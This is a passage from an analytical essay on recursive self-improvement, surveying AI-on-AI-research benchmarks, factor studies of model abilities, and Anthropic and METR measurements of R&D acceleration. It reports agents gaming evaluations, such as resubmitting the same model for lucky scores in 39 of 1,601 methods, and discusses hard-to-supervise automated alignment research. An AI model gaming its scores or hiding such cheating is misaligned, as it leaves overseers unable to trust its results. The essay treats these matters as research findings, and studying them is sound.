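The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that improving machines takes the whole economy. A better chip requires chip designers, miners, chemists, lens makers, power station workers and lorry drivers, all of whom use machines that other people made. An AI system that surpassed every chip designer would improve one part of this process, and the other parts would limit how much difference it made.

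One reply is that AI can improve for a while without better chips, for example through a new training method that gets twice as much out of the same hardware. An AI company also doesn't need to produce its own chips and electricity, because it can keep buying them as it does now. Yudkowsky goes further and suggests that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn to design proteins and use them to build its own manufacturing equipment. That assumes the engineering ability in dispute, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts it. The first two replies show that a self-improvement loop could start within the present economy, but Vinding's argument still gives a reason to expect it to slow down once the easy gains in software have run out.

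### Whether AI copies would form a culture

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, describes cumulative culture as preserving, combining and accumulating improvements over generations until they produce things no individual could have created. By that standard, many copies of an AI system could have cumulative culture. If one copy found and recorded a better way to train models, and others adopted and improved it, they would be doing what inventive societies do, according to the collective-brain account.

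Such a culture might differ from ours in the values of α and β in Henrich's formula. Software can copy a file perfectly, so α could be zero and skills would not decay, however few copies there were. But if the copies were identical and all did the same thing, β would be zero too, and the formula would then give no improvement, even with a million copies.

The copies would need different experiences, tasks or training to produce new ideas. Even then, with α at zero, a thousand copies would gain about 7.5 × β per generation and a million about 14.4 × β, so a thousand times as many copies would not quite double the rate of improvement. The model describes people learning a craft, and AI systems may divide up their work in ways it leaves out. Sharing everything immediately could also be a mistake, because copies that all adopted the first good idea might never find a better one. Derex and Boyd's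 groups did best when they were only partially connected.

Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether we describe such a system as a hundred agents or one, as long as it pursues goals coherently. But the distinction matters a good deal for the effect view. If invention belongs to cultures, a group of AI systems could out-invent people even if no member was more intelligent than a person. The effect view would still explain well where inventions come from, but it would be a much weaker objection to recursive self-improvement, because the machines could cooperate and accumulate knowledge themselves, starting with most of what people have written down.

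## Tests of AI systems on designing AI

AI systems already do some of the work of building AI, so researchers can test whether the systems that do it best are also the best at other tasks. These tests are more relevant to recursive self-improvement than studies of Finnish conscripts, because machines may combine abilities in ways that no person does.

Test scores cannot refute the component view, but its use of the word "intelligence" would be more natural if models that did well at language, mathematics and science also did well at AI research. A system that designs AI well and can do little else would support the separate-ability view, as would one that does well at almost everything except designing AI. If the effect view is right, the same model should do much better when people give it better tools, more computing power or a reliable way to check its work.

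### Design without general ability

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions two early cases of AI contributing to AI research. In 2016, researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. In 2022, researchers used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which takes up most of a neural network's computing time.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor produced the 2022 result. The ordinary way to multiply two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method from 1969 takes 49. DeepMind's researchers turned the search for a shorter method into a single-player game in which each move adds a multiplication and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. After extensive training, AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

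AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying matrices that beat the best one mathematicians had found in 50 years, but it could not hold a conversation or write a program. This specialist designer shows that a system can be good at one kind of design without having general ability. It could not have started a self-improvement loop, because it designed multiplication methods, not learning algorithms. People had also chosen the problem for it, and a computer could check every answer exactly.

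Newer systems of this kind rely on language models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the search continues from the programs that scored well. Google DeepMind reported that one of these programs shortened the training of Gemini, a family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses, by 1%. This completes one cycle of self-improvement, but the gain is small, since halving the training time would take 69 improvements of that size.

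The other system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code. It retains agents according to their scores on two programming tests, and any agent in the archive can become the parent of new ones. Its developers reported that the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, one of the two tests, which involves fixing bugs in real software. The agents rewrote the software around a language model but did not change the model itself, and Kirgis and colleagues note that parts of the search process also stayed the same.

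These two systems are poor examples of design without general ability, because their proposals come from language models that can also translate poetry and answer medical questions. They are better evidence for the effect view. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved while the model inside them stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from their tools and instructions.

### Whether models' abilities rise together

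Researchers have looked for a general factor in language models, like g in people, by treating each model as a person taking a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a strong general factor and a weaker one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found that one factor dominates. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

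| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% by one general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one general factor |
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |

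In people, a single factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance, so most of these figures suggest that abilities are more closely correlated in language models than in humans. The three-factor result is also partly compatible with this, because the factors were far from independent. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

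But the figures are hard to compare with those for people, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Suppose the average model gains 10 points a year on each of five tests. Suppose also that scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points among models released in the same year, and that within a year a model's score on one test can't be used to predict its score on another. Across five years of models, the correlation between any two tests would still be about 0.89, and a single factor would explain about 91% of the variance. We therefore can't conclude from Krakauer's 90% that the models have a common underlying ability.

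One solution is to compare models of about the same age. Krakauer did this with four tests and found that the first factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models had begun to specialise, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling knowledge. However, with only four models in the later group, even unrelated tests could easily give a figure like 64%.

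Few of these tests involve designing anything. The closest are CadEval, a test of computer-aided design, and WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code for unusual data. Both are in a larger collection analysed in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A single component accounted for about half of the variance in the collection. CadEval had a weight of 0.24 in that component and WeirdML 0.26, not far below the highest weight, 0.30, for a test of advanced science questions. Models that know more science therefore tend to be better at these small design tasks too, which is consistent with the component view.

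Epoch AI also found a second, much smaller component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which suggests that Anthropic's decision to focus on coding shaped what its models could do.

The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all the tests, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for recursive self-improvement because in a contingent world, an AI system that became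 much better at AI research would not automatically get better at anything else. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle.

### What a single score assumes

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number for its general capability. As of June 2026, Epoch AI calculated it from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so the index needs a way to compare models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method:

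score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts that GPT-4 will score 31% and GPT-5 will score 79%. It also predicts that GPT-5 will do better on every other benchmark, whatever the subject, because it always gives the higher score to the model with the higher capability. It therefore cannot represent a machine that beats people at nine abilities and loses to them at design. The index cannot be used to show that design ability rises with general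 ability, because it assumes that every ability does.

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and that they chose this approach for its simplicity. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it predicted most of them reasonably well. Models' capability scores also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of their METR time horizons, which are based largely on software tasks and were not used to fit the formula. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images.

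According to Epoch AI, highly specialised models may score low on the index even if they are very capable in their own field, so the index could miss a model that specialises in designing AI. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity would make such a model easier to notice, although AI research takes more than software engineering.

### Benchmarks of AI research

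Some benchmarks directly test the work of building AI. RE-Bench consists of seven problems in machine learning engineering. People and AI agents can attempt them under the same time limits, and a program scores the solutions. METR, which created the benchmark, reported in 2024 that the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now long out of date, but the result shows how much a comparison between people and machines can depend on the time allowed.

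Other benchmarks test whether agents can repeat existing research. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded on about 20% of CORE-Bench tasks in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. PaperBench is more demanding because the agent has to write the code itself. Reproducing results is a useful research skill, but the original researchers have already decided what to study and which experiments to run.

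Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

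As Anthropic points out, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A company's real training code has had experts working on it for years, so these figures do not mean that Claude can train AI systems 52 times as fast as before. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all started with the same code. It shows that Claude became much better at this kind of engineering in under a year. Claude also improved at many other things over the same period, so design skill and general ability again rose together, but this does not show that either depends on the other.

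### An open question and a fixed target

Two 2026 studies gave AI agents longer research projects and got very different results. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so the difference in results cannot be due to the model.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

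The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in only for problems such as a bug in the software that ran the agents. This surprised most of the experts Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

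The agents began well, with hypotheses similar to those the authors had first considered, but dismissed them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on tables of data ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had about 110 hours left. It concluded that the model's internal workings contained no useful signal, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers did, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

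A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Still, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and no human researcher attempted the questions in the six days the agents had, so it is unclear how well a person would have done. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

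In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave their agents a measurable target. The researchers chose ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves contrary to its developers' intentions, such as agreeing with whatever a user believes or stating things it has no evidence for. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on methods of training a small model to avoid it. Each method took about half an hour to run, and a separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

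The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the new training closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven improvement. For example, if a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is about 28%, but the geometric mean is 20%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero. The agents also had to avoid making the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

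The best-scoring method reduced the failure in all ten cases, including on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, but never eliminated it. In a set of runs on agreeing with users, the agents closed less than 30% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. But the researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the chosen method is. If 150 equally good methods have scores with random errors of about 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points above the average.

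| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question | Raise scores on chosen benchmarks |
| Feedback | Written reviews of draft papers | A number after every attempt |
| Final judge | Authors of the original papers | Benchmarks and automated audits |
| Human comparison | Papers that took months | One idea per proposal, with no revision |
| Result | Both papers rejected | All ten failures reduced |

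The biggest difference is the feedback. An agent with a score can try something, see that the score fell, and try something else, even if it doesn't know why the first attempt failed. An agent with an open question has to decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small. Kirgis and colleagues' agents repeatedly got this wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents seldom had to decide.

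This supports the effect view, because the same model did much better with a reliable way to check its work. Chen and colleagues also removed some of the agents' other resources. When the agents could not read one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without a survey of earlier research, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of each drop, but the results fit the view that invention depends on shared and inherited knowledge.

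### Engineering, choice of problem and judgement of results

These tests involve three kinds of work: engineering (which includes writing code and running experiments), choosing a problem, and judging what the results show. Machine design requires engineering, but it does not always require choosing the problem. An architect can design an excellent school even if someone else decided that the town needed one.

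Judging results is harder to leave out, because a designer has to know whether the design works. A benchmark can do part of this judging for the designer, as it did for Chen and colleagues' agents. Those agents were designing training methods in the full sense of the word, but people had already decided what would count as success. Kirgis and colleagues also gave their agents a problem, but the agents failed to choose good experiments and to recognise how little their results proved.

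Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement using 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

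Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that judgement is improving along with other abilities, but Anthropic was testing its own models and used another of its models as the judge.

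A self-improvement loop might make a lot of progress without good judgement if people could supply enough benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tested something close to one step of such a loop by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to produce training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model that scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch index (158 points to 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the new version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A system can therefore improve one more capable than itself, which fits Chalmers's claim that the loop could start below human level. But Sonnet 5 improved the other model's behaviour, not its intelligence, and people had already built the model it started with.

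Benchmarks can also mislead the agents that rely on them. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's score on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these became the method that the researchers reported, but an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might be harder to catch.

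Bad judgement may go unnoticed where there is no good benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI systems safe is hard to supervise, so the results could convince people and AI agents and still contain serious errors. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next system was safe. More benchmarks would help only with the failures that somebody had thought to test for, and some failures may be too rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have written a test.

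## What AI developers record and what researchers believe

Benchmarks show how AI systems perform on tasks set up for them. AI companies' records of their everyday work show more directly how far machines have taken over the design of new AI systems.

The share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how fast research progresses. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month, and Claude then adds 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude does 26% of the team's work, but the important research goes no faster. But an AI system that does 1% of the work might find an algorithm that halves the cost of every experiment.

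*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate measures for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight. One is capital's share of research spending, the fraction of the budget spent on things like computers instead of people. This share would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if a company bought more computers to train a bigger model, so a rise alone wouldn't show that AI had replaced researchers.

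### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 developed by Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The table shows the results for August 2026.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
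|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0, and less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Everything from identifying the problem to deploying the solution | None |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. By August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

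Claude "leads" at AL4 only in a limited sense, because a person still decides what needs doing and writes the prompt. The rise to 26% therefore shows that Claude is carrying out more of the research that people assign. To reach AL5, Claude would have to choose the problem itself, and Anthropic has not recorded any work at that level.

Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Claude might rate its own work too generously. It can also rate only what people write down. A researcher who decides that a project is hopeless may leave no record of her reasoning, so the index could miss some of the judgement that people still provide. Slightly generous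 ratings would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but they would make the exact figure less trustworthy.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so they can monitor figures like these. Ratings by people outside the company would be a useful check, especially if they rated a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

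### OpenAI's research intern

In a September post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work and setting the research priorities.

According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. An agent that succeeds after a person corrects it has saved that person some work, but its success doesn't show that it could have finished alone. The figure also excludes failed tasks.

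An intern in this sense resembles Anthropic's AL4 more than its AL5. OpenAI's next goal is more ambitious. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by March 2028, OpenAI aims to have a model that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment.

### How much faster progress has become

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to the findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress as it would have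 made in two years at the earlier rate.

METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

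Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two further reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement at harder ones. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling.

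Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's. According to thezvi, the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, so the public models alone showed less acceleration than there was.

Compute can matter to AI progress even if METR's finding about it is correct. If a company has always doubled its training compute every year and continues to do so, compute contributes to progress every year but doesn't explain why progress sped up. Claude's help could likewise depend on the computers it runs on and those it uses for experiments. The finding is therefore compatible with the effect view.

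Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

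### From faster employees to faster progress

In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

Even if the employees were right, a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes could keep the company from working 12 times as fast. If 45% of its work went no faster, all the work together would still take about half as long as before. The slow part might be waiting for a model to finish training, or deciding whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug.

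People may also work faster without producing much more of value. In a survey about AI tools, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher can now make ten graphs instead of three, but she may learn nothing from the extra seven.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, says this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But using several standard economic models, he calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. If Claude writes four lines where a person would have written one, eight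 times as much code does only twice as much. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

The size of the effect on overall progress is also in dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress through this channel would take an uplift about ten times larger than the company had observed. If the observed uplift was fourfold, employees would have to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research guesses that working about five times as fast would be enough.

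The table extends both estimates by assuming that each doubling of employees' speed raises the pace of progress by a fixed percentage: 14% on Anthropic's estimate and 35% on Redwood Research's.

| Increase in employees' speed | Pace of progress, Anthropic's estimate | Pace of progress, Redwood Research's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |
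| 40 times | 2.0 times | 4.9 times |

METR's results imply that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's estimate if employees really are 12 times as fast, and Redwood Research's guess if they have exaggerated and are only about four times as fast. Making researchers much faster still would bring modest gains if Anthropic's estimate is right, but large gains if Redwood Research's guess is right.

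### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

If the speed of progress doubled and then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as two years did before. That would be a large change, but an intelligence explosion requires AI to keep accelerating progress. In the growth models, whether that happens depends on the returns parameter and the generation time.

One year of data cannot easily show which is happening. If the pace jumped to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025 and then stayed constant, the year would bring 1.9 years of progress at the old pace. If the pace instead climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old level during the year, the total would be the same. In the following year, the first path would bring another 1.9 years of progress, and the second, if the climb continued, would bring 3.7.

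Progress can also speed up because of a new training method. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. These models improved about two to three times as fast as others, after a one-off jump in performance. People could have discovered the method without help from AI. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

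METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. If that is right, the resource shortage that the effect view predicts has not yet begun. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's index and projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with that research plausibly near full automation by the end of the year. The rise from under 1% to 26% gives a trend for tasks that Claude leads, but Anthropic has recorded only zeros for fully autonomous work, so there is no trend to extend for it. The last tasks left to people are also likely to be the hardest to automate.

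McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It says existing evidence is insufficient to forecast automated AI research, and notes that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

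### AI research as a category of its own

Anthropic assesses the risks of automated AI research in a separate section of its risk reports rather than inferring them from a general measure of intelligence. It has also set an early warning threshold for these risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR says that, from her reading of Anthropic's safety policy, its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed.

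A company can test separately for an ability that is part of a broader one, just as a driving examiner marks parking separately, so this practice doesn't necessarily support the separate-ability view. Anthropic also has a practical reason to watch AI research closely, because a model that speeds it up could make every other risk arrive sooner.

A threshold for acceleration fits the effect view better because it concerns the result of using a model, not just the model's skill. The same model could cross the threshold at a company with thousands of researchers and vast numbers of chips but not at a company without them, so testing the model by itself would not be enough to tell whether it crosses.

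A threshold set at full automation could also be reached too late. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the report's argument did not account for how much AI might accelerate research before automating all of it. The report also relied on a survey of model use that METR thought had too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

Forecasters also set milestones specific to AI research. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that includes a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can automate all AI R&D. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* ran this model with a one-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, and the model predicted such a system in early 2027. The post cautions that the doubling time might not stay constant.

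The forecast also relies on coding ability and research ability improving together. Systems that can finish longer and longer software tasks might become good at all of AI research, or they might become excellent programmers that still need people to choose the experiments. A forecaster can separate these achievements by setting one milestone for coding and another for research, then estimating how long the second will take after the first.

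Epoch AI proposes dividing AI research more finely, into a catalogue of tasks modelled on O*NET, a database of the tasks in American occupations. Companies could then report separately how much AI helps with "writing experiment code" and with "deciding what experiment to run next". If Anthropic divided its 26% this way, readers could see how much of it involved the judgement that AI agents have lacked in tests.

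### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release the systems involved, and what risks and regulations the researchers had in mind.

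Most participants (17) expected AI to help with programming first, then work more independently, and eventually make scientific discoveries. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, and 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet in 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned limits on data.

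The researchers disagreed more about how hard the later stages would be. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher thought that a model "really good at coding" would already be almost very good at machine learning research. A PhD student doubted that current language models could have ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work by searching through possible designs and keeping what worked.

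This resembles the dispute over whether one ability brings others with it. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two participants thought that producing ideas was easy and that telling good ones from bad was harder. A startup founder suggested watching how uneven models' abilities are. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at something else AI research requires could stall there, so he thought more even abilities would make rapid self-improvement more likely.

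Company researchers and academics both have reasons to be biased. Company researchers see new systems first, but companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Academics can criticise the companies more freely, but some participants described a culture in which taking an intelligence explosion seriously could harm a person's reputation. We therefore can't tell whether someone's argument is sound from where they work.

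The interviews cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They recruited seven participants through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who found the subject absurd would have been less likely to be invited or to accept. Even if the sample had been random, a result of 20 out of 25 would be compatible with a share of about 61% to 91% in the whole population.

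The classification of answers is also uncertain. Field alone developed the themes from the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. Claude helped sort participants into the categories used in some comparisons between companies and universities. The paper's definition of an intelligence explosion also varies, from "exponential growth" in one version to explosive growth beyond human comprehension in another, and a person could expect the first without expecting the second.

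The interviews also took place before most of the changes that Anthropic and METR recorded. One participant suggested watching for AI that could make AI researchers ten times as productive. By October 2026, Anthropic's employees claimed to be 12 times as productive, but METR estimated that the company's progress had about doubled.
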